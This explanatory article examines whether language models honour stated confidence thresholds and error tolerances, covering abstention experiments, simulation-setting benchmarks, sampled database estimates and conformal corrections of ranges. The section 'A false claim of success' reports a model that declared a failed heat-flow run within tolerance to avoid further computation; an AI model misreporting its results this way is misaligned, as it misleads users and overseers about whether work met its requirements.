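| Gemini 3 Pro | 0.46 | −0.05 | −1.50 | 75% |
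| GPT-5 | 0.18 | −0.31 | −1.34 | 77% |
| Grok 4 | 0.22 | −0.17 | −1.19 | 78% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 0.14 | −0.20 | −1.01 | 80% |

The last column follows from the formula for the average score. Gemini 3 Pro's −1.50 means its answer rate times (accuracy − 0.9) equals −0.15. The answer rate can't be more than 1, so the accuracy can't be more than 0.75. If the model declined some questions, its accuracy on the rest was below 0.75.

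Kalai and colleagues found that, in all cases but one, the models declined more questions as the threshold rose. At t = 0.5, stating the rule raised GPT-5's score from 0.05 to 0.18 and Grok 4's from 0.02 to 0.22. But at 0.75 and 0.9, the models declined far too rarely, and each would have scored better by declining every question.

A simple check improved the scores of all four models at every threshold, for example from 0.18 to 0.30 for GPT-5 at t = 0.5. The team had each model answer every question twice, asked the same model whether the two replies agreed, and replaced the answer with "I don't know" if they didn't.

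### "I abstain"

A rise in abstention does not always mean that a model is obeying the instruction, as Moon's experiments from November 2026 show. Moon tested three successive training stages each of OLMo 3, OLMo 2, Tulu 3 and SmolLM3, for a total of 12 open models with 3 to 8 billion parameters. The models answered short factual questions from two public sets, TriviaQA and PopQA.

Moon used the wording of Kalai and colleagues, both alone and with one extra line: Reply with only your answer, or with "I abstain". On 500 of the questions, the 12 models declined this often on average:

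| Prompt | No threshold | t = 0.5 | t = 0.75 | t = 0.9 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Without the extra line | 4% | 24% | 20% | 19% |
| With the extra line | 54% | 93% | 91% | 92% |

The extra line raised abstention from 20 to 91 percent at a threshold of 0.75. With the line, raising the threshold from 0.5 to 0.9 lowered abstention by 0.8 percentage points. Without it, the same increase lowered abstention by 5.5 points, so the models answered slightly more often when the user demanded more certainty.

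Other changes of wording also affected abstention more than the threshold did. At t = 0.75, the abstention rate was 10 percent with a prompt beginning "Only answer if you are more than 75% sure", which is close to what a person would type. It was 35 percent with another paraphrase that spelled out the points, and 55 percent with a line that gave no threshold and only invited the model to say "I don't know".

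With the extra line, abstention couldn't rise much from 93 percent, but without the line it had plenty of room to rise and didn't. Moon also tested eight other open models, with 7 to 32 billion parameters, and four of them abstained on only 38 to 66 percent of questions with the line. Raising the threshold from 0.5 to 0.9 increased their abstention rates by at most 3.4 percentage points.

A more serious objection is that the models may have followed the instruction but underestimated their chances of being right. A model that gives nearly all its answers less than a 50 percent chance of being right should decline nearly every question at all three thresholds. With the extra line, the decisions are largely consistent with this, as Moon acknowledges. But such estimates would be far too low. When Moon forced the models to answer, they got between 35 and 61 percent of the questions right, and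 with better estimates they would have answered 46 percent of the questions at t = 0.5.

Pessimism can't explain the decisions models made without the extra line. If a model's beliefs stay fixed and it declines a question at t = 0.5, it must also decline that question at t = 0.9. Moon stated five thresholds from 0.5 to 0.99 and looked for questions that a model declined at one threshold but answered at a higher one. Models did this on 13.5 percent of questions on average, and the released version of OLMo 3 did it on 40.1 percent. The experiment can't rule out that stating a threshold changes a model's beliefs. Some of the reversals may also be noise. When Moon sampled five replies from OLMo 3 to each of 100 questions at t = 0.75, the model made the same decision all five times on only 45 questions.

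The figures depend somewhat on what counts as abstaining. A language model graded the replies, and more than a third of the abstentions it found for prompts without the extra line didn't declare an abstention in the first sentence. For three of the four model families, this was true of nearly all such abstentions, so a program that searches the first sentence for phrases such as "I don't know" would record almost none. Under that stricter count, abstention still did not rise with the threshold when the extra line was present.

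### When the prompt supplies the probability

A model might fail to follow a threshold because it doesn't know how likely its answer is to be right. Moon tested this by giving the model the probability. The prompt contained a question, the model's earlier answer, the chance that the answer was correct (80 percent, for example), and the threshold rule. The model then had to choose whether to give the answer or abstain. At 80 percent, it should answer when the threshold t is 0.5 and abstain when t is 0.9.

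The threshold made almost no difference. On a scale where 0 means the model ignores the threshold and 1 means it follows the rule exactly, the 12 models averaged 0.037. This scale gives low scores to models that respond gradually instead of switching at the threshold, so Moon also estimated the supplied probability at which each model became more likely than not to answer. As the stated threshold rose from 0.5 to 0.9, this switching point rose from 0.55 to 0.68 for OLMo 3, about a third as much as it should have. For Tulu 3, it fell from 0.11 to 0.05.

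The test doesn't fully show why the models failed. Tulu 3 and SmolLM3 weighted their own assessment of the answer about as heavily as the probability in the prompt, so they may have discounted that probability instead of misapplying the rule. OLMo 3 relied mostly on the supplied probability but still didn't apply the threshold properly. When Moon removed the question and answer and posed the same choice in the abstract, the average rose to 0.182, and one version of Tulu 3 reached 0.51. Some of these models can evidently compare two numbers, but they mostly fail to do so when they have an actual answer to give.

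### Applying the threshold outside the model

A program can apply the threshold if the model doesn't. Moon had each model answer every question, then showed it the answer in a fresh chat and asked whether it was true or false. The probability the model assigns to "true", called P(True), measures its confidence. P(True) is usually a poor estimate of the chance that an answer is right, so Moon corrected it using questions with known answers. For example, if answers with a P(True) near 0.95 are right 60 percent of the time, the corrected value is 0.6. The program then returns an answer only if its corrected value is above t.

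The answer rate can now only fall as the threshold rises, because the program makes the comparison. Here are the averages for the 12 models, next to those for the prompt with the "I abstain" line:

| Threshold | Answer rate, prompt | Accuracy, prompt | Answer rate, program | Accuracy, program |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 7% | 82% | 46% | 71% |
| 0.75 | 9% | 84% | 17% | 82% |
| 0.9 | 8% | 81% | 4% | 89% |

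At t = 0.5 the program scored 0.18 and the prompt 0.05. Most of this gain probably came from answering more questions, since Moon found no clear difference in accuracy when both methods answered the same number. At the higher thresholds the program gained little. It came close to 90 percent accuracy at t = 0.9, but only by withholding 96 percent of the answers, even though about 47 percent of the answers were right. The corrected P(True) doesn't separate right answers from wrong ones well enough for the program to release more.

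These results are also close to a best case, because the questions used for the correction came from the same mix as the test questions. When Moon fitted the correction on TriviaQA and applied it to PopQA, which includes many obscure subjects, the program answered 29 percent of questions at t = 0.75. Judging by its score, only about 52 percent of those answers were right. It did worse than declining every question, and worse than the prompt with the "I abstain" line. A correction fitted on PopQA was too cautious on TriviaQA, which did less harm. The program still beat the prompt at t = 0.5, and the two did not clearly differ at t = 0.75.

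So the user can reliably control how often the model answers, but the accuracy of those answers depends on exchangeability. Conformal methods for abstention add a formal guarantee, but they require a similar assumption.

The correction doesn't need much data if the questions match. For OLMo 3 at t = 0.75, 200 questions with known answers were enough for a slightly positive score, but 100 were not. Without the correction, the score was −0.89. Using the model's stated confidence without a correction would probably be no better, because OLMo 3 stated at least 90 percent confidence in 93 percent of its answers.

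### Training on some thresholds and testing on others

Moon also tried to teach OLMo 3 the rule by fine-tuning it on example replies (reinforcement learning, which trains on the score itself, is a different approach). The examples came from 2,276 TriviaQA questions. At stated thresholds of 0.5 and 0.9, the target reply was an answer if the corrected P(True) was above the threshold and "I don't know" otherwise. Moon then tested thresholds that had not appeared in training. Later, a second version trained on four thresholds instead of two. These are the answer rates:

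| Stated threshold | 0.3 | 0.5 | 0.6 | 0.75 | 0.9 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trained on 0.5 and 0.9 | 17% | 31% | 4% | 1% | 0% |
| Trained on 0.3, 0.5, 0.7 and 0.9 | 64% | 27% | 19% | 5% | 0% |
| External program | 68% | 36% | 27% | 10% | 1% |

The first version answered less often at a threshold of 0.3 than at 0.5, whereas a model that understood the threshold would answer at least as often at 0.3. It may have had too little to learn from. It was trained on only two thresholds, and at one of them, t = 0.9, only 3.3 percent of the training questions had an answer as their target, so that threshold effectively taught it to always decline.

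The version trained on four thresholds did much better. Its answer rate fell steadily as the threshold rose, it reversed itself on only 0.1 percent of questions, and it scored above 0 at the untrained thresholds of 0.4 and 0.6. At 0.75 it did no better than declining everything. It also failed a test that Moon fixed in advance, mainly because its decisions at an untrained threshold matched the external program's decisions there no better than those at a neighbouring trained threshold. That test seems rather strict to me as a measure of obedience, since a model could follow the threshold well without copying the program question by question.

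More worryingly, both versions mostly stopped abstaining when Moon added "Keep your reply to a few words." to the prompt. At t = 0.75, their answer rates rose from a few percent to about 93 percent. A user who asked for brevity would disable the safeguard without knowing it.

Qwen2.5-7B did better than OLMo 3 after the same training on two thresholds. It scored 0.09 at a threshold of 0.75, which was not used in training, up from −0.05. Moon also trained both models to state their confidence accurately. In two of three runs, OLMo 3 learned to say 29 percent for nearly every answer. Qwen2.5-7B learned to vary its confidence, and applying a threshold to that confidence afterwards gave a score of 0.07. Each Qwen result comes from a single training run.

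### Is it a matter of size?

The leading models that Kalai and colleagues tested declined to answer more often as the threshold rose, but Moon's small models didn't. Both studies used the same template, so the wording of the rule can't be the reason. Model size is the obvious explanation, and more evidence supports it. In *Causal Evidence that Language Models use Confidence to Drive Behavior*, Kumaran, Daw and colleagues (2026) studied GPT-4o, Gemma 3 27B, DeepSeek 671B and Qwen 80B on 1,000 SimpleQA questions with four options each. They measured each model's confidence, then gave it the option to abstain. Confidence predicted abstention about ten times as strongly as alternatives such as the content of the question.

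They also showed that confidence affects whether a model abstains, at least in Gemma. They recorded the model's internal activity on questions where it was confident and questions where it was not, and took the difference. Adding this difference to the activity on new questions made the model abstain less, and subtracting it made it abstain more. Finally, they varied the threshold in the instructions and concluded that models use their confidence to carry out the stated policy.

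The models don't necessarily apply the threshold correctly, though. According to Moon, GPT-4o still abstained on 47 percent of questions in that experiment when the threshold was 10 percent. With four options and one right answer, the top choice must have at least a 25 percent chance of being right, so GPT-4o should never have abstained. Kumaran and colleagues also left Llama 3.1 70B out of their analysis because it abstained on only 4 percent of questions when given the choice, so their results describe only models that already abstained more often.

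Other evidence suggests that the problem is not limited to small models. Moon reports that in RiskEval, a test by Wang and colleagues (2026) that also covers larger models, abstention barely changed when the stated penalty for errors did. Scores did improve when the researchers applied a threshold to the models' stated confidence afterwards. Moon's own tests include two OLMo models with 32 billion parameters. With the "I abstain" line, raising the threshold from 0.5 to 0.9 changed their abstention rate by less than one percentage point.

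Larger models responded more to a supplied probability in the three families where Moon could compare sizes. Qwen3-14B scored 0.46, while the small models averaged 0.037 on the same scale. But when Qwen3-14B had to judge its own answers, the higher threshold raised its abstention by only 3.4 points. Size seems to help a model compare a supplied probability with the threshold, but that doesn't necessarily help it apply the threshold to its own answers.

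How the prompt lays out the task may matter as much. Kumaran and colleagues told their models to choose an answer, rate their confidence in it, and only then compare the rating with the threshold. Moon's models had to do all of this silently. Kalai and colleagues' four models reason before they reply, so they could have worked through the same steps unprompted. Moon did test a reasoning version of OLMo 3. It abstained on 35 percent of questions at t = 0.75 and 38 percent at t = 0.9, but with 100 questions the true change could be anywhere from −6 to +12 points. An experiment that gave both kinds of prompt to the same models, across several model sizes, would settle much of this.

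### Abstaining often, and abstaining well

A high abstention rate is weak evidence that a model obeys the threshold. On 200 questions from a cleaned-up version of SimpleQA, OLMo 3 declined 88 percent at t = 0.75 and answered the other 24 incorrectly. Its score of −0.36 was still close to GPT-5's −0.31, although the question sets and graders differed. At t = 0.9 it scored −1.17, better than Gemini 3 Pro's −1.50, even though Gemini can answer far more questions correctly.

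A model can also choose sensibly which questions to decline while ignoring the threshold. OLMo 2 32B scored 0.33 at t = 0.75 on Moon's 500 questions without the "I abstain" line. It declined 36 percent of them, so about 88 percent of its answers were right, well above the 75 percent the user asked for. But it declined 40 percent at t = 0.5 and 37 percent at t = 0.9, so the threshold had little effect on how often it declined. If its accuracy was still 88 percent at t = 0.9, it narrowly missed the 90 percent the user asked for, and its score was slightly negative.

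The four leading models have the opposite problem. They respond to the threshold in the right direction but still give too many answers that fall below it.

Whether models decline the right questions is harder to measure than whether they respond. Moon compared the questions each small model declined with the same number of questions whose answers ranked lowest on P(True). On average, the models declined about 7 more questions per 100 refusals that they would have answered correctly than the ranking did. But the difference ranged from 29 fewer to 19 more across the 12 models, and it changed when Moon accounted for answers that had changed between prompts.

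## Can an AI deliver an estimate within 5 percent?

An AI can deliver an estimate within 5 percent if it can measure and reduce its error, which depends on the quantity being estimated. A computer can calculate the temperature inside a heated plate as precisely as the user likes, given enough computing time. An AI can use a random sample of a shop's reviews to estimate what share of them complain about delivery, and the estimate gets closer to the true share as the sample grows. But an AI can only guess next year's silver price.

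For a calculation, a program can repeat the work at a finer resolution and see how much the result changes. For a sample, a formula gives the likely error. In both cases the program can keep working until the error is below 5 percent before answering. A guess can't be refined this way. Past guesses might show that a model comes within 5 percent on 40 percent of similar questions, but that doesn't make the next guess more accurate. The models in QuantSightBench missed the answer more often than requested even though they could give ranges of any width, which a fixed tolerance doesn't allow.

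Tools can let a model calculate an answer it would otherwise have to guess. The models in FermiEval had to guess how many pennies would cover Pennsylvania, but a model that can look up the areas of Pennsylvania and a penny only has to divide the first by the second.

### Choosing the settings of a simulation

Physics simulators divide space and time into small steps. Smaller steps reduce the error, but the computation required can grow with the square or cube of the resolution. In *SimulCost*, Cao, Lai and colleagues (2026) tested whether language models can choose steps that are small enough without wasting computation. They used 11 simulators from fluid dynamics, solid mechanics and plasma physics, and built 2,643 tasks in which the model chooses a setting such as the number of grid cells. Experts set three accuracy levels for each simulator. For gas flow in one dimension, the error limits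 were 8, 2 and 1 percent.

In one version the model had a single guess. In the other it had up to ten trials, and after each one a tool reported the error and whether it was within the limit.

| Model | One guess, all levels | One guess, high accuracy | Up to ten trials, all levels | Cost of the trials (plain scan = 1) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 61.5% | 49.9% | 80.8% | 1.5 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 52.7% | 41.0% | 66.1% | 2.7 |
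| GPT-OSS-120B | 48.5% | 33.8% | 77.1% | 1.5 |
| Qwen3-32B | 46.3% | 34.6% | 67.7% | 1.7 |
| Llama 3 70B | 44.8% | 34.4% | 70.6% | 2.3 |

Trials helped most when the limit was strict, raising average success at high accuracy from 47 to 77 percent on tasks that appear in both versions. More reasoning didn't clearly help, since GPT-5 did about equally well overall at minimal, medium and high effort. These models date from 2025 or earlier, and current ones may well do better.

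The plain scan in the last column is a short program that uses no language model. It starts with a coarse setting and refines it by a fixed ratio, for example by halving the step, until two successive results agree to within the limit. It succeeded on 93.5 percent of tasks where finer settings are always more accurate. That figure overstates the scan's reliability, because Cao and colleagues kept only tasks that their search had solved. The cost column leaves out failed runs. Including them lowers the figure for four of the five models, to between 0.9 and 2.1 times the cost of the scan, and raises it to 2.9 for Llama 3 70B. Cao and colleagues recommend that the model call a scanning program instead of searching itself, which seems right.

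### A false claim of success

In one heat-flow task, the error limit was 0.0003. The model tried eight grid spacings and got stuck near 0.025, where the error was 0.000307. The tool reported each time that the result had not converged. With two trials left, the model stopped and wrote that 0.000307 "meets the 0.0003 tolerance".

The excess was only 2 percent, but it wasn't hard to avoid. Halving the spacing from 0.05 to 0.025 had cut the error by a factor of four, so halving it again would probably have met the limit easily. The false claim avoided that step, which would have taken more than twice as much computation as all eight trials together. A program that released the answer only when the tool reported convergence would have caught the false claim.

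Cao and colleagues present this run as an example and don't report how often such claims occur. A model can only make a false claim of success in a run that failed, so the failure rates with up to ten trials limit such claims to at most 19 percent of GPT-5's runs and 34 percent of Claude 3.7 Sonnet's. The real figures are probably lower, because some runs failed by running out of trials. In another failed run, the model met the error limit on its first trial but kept refining. It used about 15,000 times as much computation and ended on a simulation that broke down.

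The convergence check can understate the error, because it usually compares a run with a finer run instead of the exact answer, which nobody knows. If halving the step halves the error, the difference between the two runs is only half the coarser run's error, so a difference of 5 percent means the coarser result is about 10 percent off. If halving the step cuts the error to a quarter, as in the heat-flow task, the coarser result is about 6.7 percent off. Delivering the finer result keeps the error within 5 percent in both cases.

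A check can also pass when both runs are badly wrong. In another heat-flow task, the model had to choose how small the temperature changes should become before the simulator stopped. It chose 0.1, and the simulator stopped after a single pass over the grid, long before heat from the walls could have reached the middle. The check used a stricter value of 0.01, but that run also stopped after one pass. The two results were identical, so the tool reported an error of zero, and the model accepted it. The same report listed only one pass, which was a sign that something was wrong.

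### How many records does a 5 percent tolerance take?

Suppose that 20 percent of a shop's reviews complain about delivery, and someone reads a random sample of n reviews to estimate that share. Call the true share p. The estimate has a standard error of √(p(1 − p)/n), and in 95 percent of samples it falls within 1.96 standard errors of p. To stay within a relative error e, the sample has to satisfy

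1.96 × √(p(1 − p)/n) ≤ e × p

Solving for n gives

n ≥ 1.96² × (1 − p)/(p × e²)

If the true share is 20 percent (p = 0.2) and the allowed relative error is 5 percent (e = 0.05), the required sample is 3.84 × 4/0.0025, or about 6,150 reviews. With a sample that size, the estimate will be between 19 and 21 percent in about 95 samples out of 100.

Halving the tolerance quadruples the sample needed. Rarer things also require larger samples. Estimating a share of 5 percent takes about 29,200 records, and a share of 1 percent takes about 152,000. The size of the whole collection hardly affects these numbers unless it is small. With only 10,000 reviews in total, about 3,800 would be enough.

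For an average, the squared ratio of the standard deviation to the mean replaces (1 − p)/p in the sample size calculation. If the standard deviation of the orders equals their mean, the AI needs to sample about 1,540 orders, and if it is three times the mean, the AI needs nine times as many.

"Within 5 percent" of a 20 percent share could also mean within 5 percentage points, from 15 to 25 percent, which requires only 246 reviews. *Analytical Queries for Unstructured Data* (Kang, 2025) distinguishes the two as relative and absolute error targets, and some data systems have a separate keyword for each. An AI that gets the request in ordinary language should ask which one the user means, or at least say which one it has assumed.

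### When the sample size depends on the answer

The formula is awkward to use because it requires p, the number the user is asking for. *PilotDB* (Zhu, Jin and colleagues, 2025) describes a program that deals with this by sampling twice. The program sits between the user and an ordinary database, and accepts a tolerance and a probability along with each question.

It first runs a pilot query on a tiny sample, by default 0.05 percent of the largest table it has to scan. From the pilot it calculates a low estimate of the answer and a high estimate of the variance, both of which increase the sample size. It then works out how much data it needs if both estimates are right, draws a new sample of that size, and computes the answer from it. If sampling would take more work than reading everything, it runs the exact query instead.

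Either pilot estimate can fail, and so can the final sample, so PilotDB splits the 5 percent chance of failure allowed by a 95 percent guarantee equally among the three. Suppose a pilot sample of 1,000 reviews contains 200 complaints. At a failure probability of 1.67 percent, the low estimate of the share is 17.3 percent, and the final step needs 98.3 percent confidence instead of 95. Together with the high estimate of the variance, this raises the required sample to about 13,500 reviews, more than double the 6,150 that would be enough if the share were known in advance.

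With this caution, the error was always below the limit when Zhu and colleagues ran queries from five benchmarks 20 times each at several tolerances. The largest errors were about half of what the user had allowed. With a 5 percent tolerance, the program was up to 126 times as fast as an exact query.

A simpler program could easily have exceeded the promised error. Databases store records in blocks, and reading a few whole blocks is much faster than picking out single records. But records in the same block often resemble each other, so they carry less information than independent ones. When Zhu and colleagues replaced their own statistics with the standard formula, errors reached 52 times the tolerance. In a query that combined samples from two tables, the textbook 95 percent interval contained the true value as little as 8 percent of the time. An AI that writes its own sampling code could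 make this mistake with no visible sign.

Some questions don't suit sampling. The largest order in a database may be a single record that the sample misses, so PilotDB passes requests for a maximum or minimum to the database, which reads every record.

### Errors in sums, products and differences

Many answers combine several estimates. If an AI estimates revenue as the number of orders times the average order value, and each factor is too high by a relative error e′, the product is too high by (1 + e′)² − 1. To keep that within 5 percent, each factor has to be within √1.05 − 1, or about 2.5 percent. Halving the tolerance quadruples the required sample, so each factor needs roughly four times as many records as it would if it only had to be within 5 percent itself.

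Division requires about the same accuracy. In the worst case the top number is too high and the bottom one too low, so both have to be within 2.4 percent. The areas of Pennsylvania and a penny need to be about that accurate for the number of pennies to be within 5 percent. (Zhu and colleagues' bound for ratios is slightly too small. It gives 4.9 percent for two errors of 2.5 percent, but the worst case is 5.1 percent.) A sum of positive estimates that are each within 5 percent is also within 5 percent.

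Subtraction is much worse, and PilotDB's rules don't cover it. Suppose a firm has revenue of 100 and costs of 90, and the AI knows both to within 5 percent. It could estimate revenue at 105 and costs at 85.5, which gives a profit of 19.5 when the true profit is 10. To guarantee the profit to within 5 percent, it would need to know both numbers to within about 0.26 percent, which would take samples 361 times as large.

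Reports with many numbers need larger samples too. In PilotDB, "within 5 percent, with 95 percent probability" means a 95 percent probability that all the numbers in a reply are within 5 percent. For a table with 20 groups, PilotDB therefore allows each group a failure probability of 0.25 percent, which multiplies the sample for each group by about 2.4.

### Counting things in text

A database can't search a column of reviews for "complains about delivery", because someone first has to read each review. A language model can read them, but it is slow and expensive, so having it read only a sample saves time and money. In systems that do this, the model that reads the reviews is called the oracle model, because the system treats its labels as correct.

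Hui, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *LLM-Driven Online Aggregation for Unstructured Text Analytics*, built a system that shows a running estimate while the model is still reading. It also shows an interval that narrows as the model labels more texts, and the user can stop when the interval is narrow enough. The system groups similar texts and samples from the groups to narrow the interval faster. The time needed to reach a 5 percent bound depended heavily on the question. Averages over texts that meet a condition, such as the length of positive film reviews, took 2.6 percent of the time needed to read everything. The share of neutral reviews took 17.7 percent. Questions where the model had to extract a number from each text, such as the age in a CV, took 61.1 percent.

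The interval sometimes stops narrowing before it reaches the target. In *Query-Centric Optimization of AI Workflows via Approximate Query Processing and Proxy Models*, Wang, Xu and Chan (2026) replayed eight standard database queries, using known labels in place of a model's. They aimed for an interval of 10 percent either side and added records in batches of 1 percent. When 30 or 50 percent of the records matched the condition, the error fell below 10 percent after fewer than a tenth of the labels. With the natural labels, the interval stopped narrowing for two queries on tables of fewer than 10,000 rows, and ending the sampling there left average errors of 31 and 20 percent.

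The program did give a warning in those cases, since the intervals were still 63 and 40 percent either side. The tolerance is only safe if the system passes that warning on and doesn't present the estimate as finished. Checking an interval after every batch also makes it less reliable than its stated confidence level, as Wang and colleagues acknowledge. Reading every record would have removed the sampling error and is probably the best choice for a table that small.

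### Within 5 percent of what?

All of these intervals describe how far the sample estimate may be from the result of running the oracle model on the whole collection, but they don't account for the oracle model's own mistakes. Hui and colleagues compared two models' labels with the correct ones and found that 90 to 95 percent were right for news topics and 84 to 88 percent for the sentiment of film reviews.

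Labeling errors can push an estimate outside a 5 percent tolerance. If 20 percent of a shop's reviews complain about delivery, and a model correctly labels 95 percent of complaints and 95 percent of other reviews, then in every hundred reviews it finds 19 of the 20 complaints but also flags 4 of the other 80. It reports 23 percent, which is 15 percent too high. Reading more reviews reduces the random error but doesn't correct this bias. The relative error is much larger when complaints are rarer. The same model would report a true share of 2 percent as 6.8 percent.

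Wang and colleagues show the same effect by flipping 5 percent of the labels at random. In one query, this changed the exact answer by 270 percent. The sampled estimate was within 3.3 percent of the answer based on the flipped labels, but 275 percent away from the original answer. In another query, the flips changed the exact answer by only 1.1 percent. Random flips may differ from the mistakes a real model makes, but the test shows that the sampling error is a poor guide to the total error.

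Mistakes can also cancel out if the model misses as many complaints as it wrongly flags, but a user can't count on that. A share can't be off by more than the fraction of labels that are wrong. To keep a 20 percent share within one percentage point, whatever mistakes the model makes, 99 percent of its labels would have to be right, and that leaves no room for sampling error.

Hui and colleagues report estimates within 1 percent of the truth after less than 4 percent of the full reading time, even though their models mislabelled some texts. But they were estimating average "likes" and views for news articles, using artificial counts added to the data. If those counts are unrelated to an article's topic, putting an article under the wrong topic barely changes the average. Counting the articles on each topic would have been a harder test.

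### Correcting the count with human labels

A technique called prediction-powered inference can remove the model's bias without asking people to read everything. Agius-D'Arrigo, Ju and colleagues (2026), in *SignalCount*, describe the idea: average a cheap model's predictions over all the records, then correct that average by the model's error on a small sample with trusted labels. If people provide the trusted labels, the estimate is

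corrected share = the model's share over all reviews + average of (human label − model label) over the sample

where each label is 1 for a complaint and 0 otherwise. Say the model reports 23 percent for the whole collection. In the random sample that people also read, it flags 3 percentage points more than they do. The corrected share is 20 percent.

The correction works for any model because the human sample measures the model's mistakes, but a more accurate model reduces the number of human labels needed. When the model and human labels mostly agree, most of the differences between them are zero, so a smaller sample is enough to estimate their average precisely. If the model is 95 percent accurate on both kinds of review, the differences have a variance of about 0.049, compared with 0.16 for the human labels, and the number of human labels needed falls in the same proportion.

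Kang describes a closely related method, control variates, which multiplies the model's contribution by a factor chosen to make the variance as small as possible. The variance then falls by the square of the correlation between the two sets of labels. Here is what both methods would need to estimate a 20 percent share within 5 percent, at 95 percent confidence, if the model has already labelled every review:

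| Accuracy of the model's labels | Share the model reports | Human labels, simple correction | Human labels, best factor |
|---|---|---|---|
| No model | none | 6,150 | 6,150 |
| 84% | 29.6% | 5,790 | 3,970 |
| 95% | 23.0% | 1,890 | 1,650 |
| 99% | 20.6% | 380 | 370 |

An estimate within 5 percent needs more than a handful of human labels unless the model is nearly perfect. At 84 percent accuracy, the simple correction barely reduces the number of labels needed. The last row is too optimistic, because 380 labels would contain only about four disagreements, too few for the formula to be reliable.

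People have to label a random sample of the same collection for the same question. Kang warns that a model's mistakes can depend on the thing being studied. For example, a program that counts cars might miss more of them in bad weather, so a correction measured on sunny days would be wrong for a rainy month. The result is also only as accurate as the human labels, which contain mistakes too.

Collecting fresh labels may take too long for an interactive tool, so Agius-D'Arrigo and colleagues at the company OuterSignal reuse old ones. Their system takes a few seconds to estimate how many customer records match a description typed by the user. In a medical database, for example, the user might describe people who stopped taking a drug for a particular reason. A fast classifier scores at most 1,000 records, and the system converts the scores into probabilities using past verdicts from a slower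 language model that acts as judge.

The 90 percent intervals contained the judge's count in 92 percent of estimates for customers whose data was not used in the fitting. The estimates themselves ran about 15 percent too high in total. The conversion was nearly right on average over all records but not for each description, and a larger sample can't fix that, so the intervals have to be wide. In an illustrative example, an estimate of 2,000 patients comes with a range of 418 to 2,808. That may be enough to decide whether a trial can find its patients, but it is far wider than a 5 percent tolerance. The range is also only for the judge's count, and Agius-D'Arrigo and colleagues did not test the judge's accuracy.

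## Can a conformal correction make ranges keep their promised coverage?

A conformal correction can bring a model's ranges up to the requested coverage on average, as long as new questions resemble the ones used to calculate the correction. It doesn't guarantee that coverage for any particular question, and it often makes the ranges several times wider. The correction changes only the model's replies, so it doesn't require retraining or access to the model's internals.

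### The correction, step by step

Say a company wants 90 percent ranges for figures such as the percentage of adults in a country who smoke. It collects n questions with known answers and asks the model for a 90 percent range on each. For a range from l to u and a true value y, it computes a score:

s = max(l − y, y − u)

The score is the distance from the true value to the nearer end of the range, counted as negative when the true value lies inside the range. For a range of 20 to 30, a true value of 34 gives a score of 4, and a true value of 28 gives −2.

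The company then sorts the scores from smallest to largest and takes the one in place k, where

k = ⌈(1 − α)(n + 1)⌉

and the brackets mean rounding up. With 99 questions and a requested level of 90 percent, k is 0.9 × 100 = 90. If 70 of the 99 ranges contained the truth, those 70 fill the first places, and the 90th score is the 20th smallest miss. If that miss was 6 points, the company moves both ends of every new range outwards by 6, so a range of 20 to 30 becomes 14 to 36. With an overly cautious model, the 90th score might be −2, and the same range would shrink to 22 to 28.

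This method is a form of split conformal prediction, so called because the data is split to keep the calibration questions out of the model's training. *Conformalized Quantile Regression* (Romano, Patterson and Candès, 2019) introduced this score for statistical models that predict a lower and an upper percentile, and FermiEval's corrected ranges use the same method. The older standard method adds the same margin to both sides of a single best guess, so every range is equally wide. Romano and colleagues compared the two on simulated data where some values were much harder to predict than others. With a 90 percent target, both methods' ranges contained the true value about 91 percent of the time, but the average width was 2.91 with the fixed margin and 1.99 with their method. If a model gives wider ranges on harder questions, the correction preserves that difference.

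### Why the guarantee holds

The corrected range contains the truth exactly when the new question's score is no larger than q, the 90th-smallest calibration score. Ranking the new score with the 99 calibration scores gives 100 places, and under exchangeability the new score is equally likely to land in any of them, assuming no ties. It is below q if it lands in one of the first 90 places, because fewer than 90 calibration scores then lie below it, and above q otherwise. The probability that the range contains the truth is therefore 90/100.

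In general the probability is k/(n + 1), which is at least 1 − α and exceeds it by less than 1/(n + 1). Ties can only raise the probability. The guarantee holds even for a badly overconfident model, but the correction is then large.

The formula also sets a minimum number of calibration questions, because a list of n scores has no kth score if k is larger than n. A 99 percent request needs at least 99 questions, and with exactly 99, the correction equals the largest miss in the set. With 98, only an infinite range has the guarantee. A 90 percent request needs at least 9 questions, a 95 percent request needs 19, and the 99.8 percent requests in FermiEval need 499.

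### Luck in the calibration set

The 90 percent is an average over possible calibration sets as well as over new questions. A company usually has one calibration set and keeps using it. If the model did unusually well on the calibration questions by chance, q is too small and every later range is too narrow.

When questions are independent and come from one source, the true coverage from one calibration set follows a beta distribution with parameters k and n + 1 − k. As *Conformal Prediction via Transported Beta Laws* (2026) points out, the conformal guarantee controls only the mean of this distribution. With 99 calibration questions and a 90 percent request, the distribution has a mean of 90 percent and a standard deviation of 3 percentage points, and about 6 percent of calibration sets leave the true coverage below 85 percent. With 999 questions, the standard deviation falls to 0.9 points.

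A company that can't collect more questions can reduce the risk of low coverage by using a higher score. Moving from the 90th of 99 scores to the 95th cuts the chance that true coverage is below 90 percent from 46 percent to 2.5 percent, but it makes the ranges wider.

*Analyzing Uncertainty of LLM-as-a-Judge* (2025) shows the effect of sample size in practice. It uses 25, 50, 75 or 100 percent of the calibration data to build ranges for the correct ratings of texts that a language model has graded. With more data, coverage varied less and was higher on average. Only the smaller variation follows from the beta distribution, since average coverage should reach the requested level at any sample size. Several correct ratings fell just outside their ranges, and extending each range to the next whole rating was enough to include them.

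### Quantities of very different size

The recipe adds the same number to every range, which makes no sense if some questions are about bicycle spokes and others are about national budgets. If a fifth of the questions are about budgets, the 90th score will probably be a miss of some billions of dollars. Adding billions to a range for the number of spokes guarantees that it contains the truth, but makes it useless. Since the small-number questions then have 100 percent coverage, the average reaches 90 percent even if the budget ranges contain the truth only half the time. The theorem still holds, although the budget ranges are unreliable.

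For positive quantities, the usual remedy is to take logarithms of l, u and y before computing the scores. The correction then becomes a factor. If q corresponds to a factor of 1.5, a range of 20 to 60 becomes 13 to 90, and a range of 20 to 60 billion becomes 13 to 90 billion. (FermiEval's answers are powers of ten, so its correction already works on a log scale.)

In *Bayesian Elicitation with LLMs*, Hobor, Brcic and colleagues (2026) used another correction, dividing each error by the width of the model's own range. They asked 11 models, including GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Pro, for 95 percent ranges on 400 statistics about personality, health and jobs. As in OpenEstimate, these statistics don't appear in print and have to be computed from raw data. The ranges contained the true value only 9 to 44 percent of the time. After the correction, coverage was close to 95 percent for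 most combinations of model, reasoning effort and subject.

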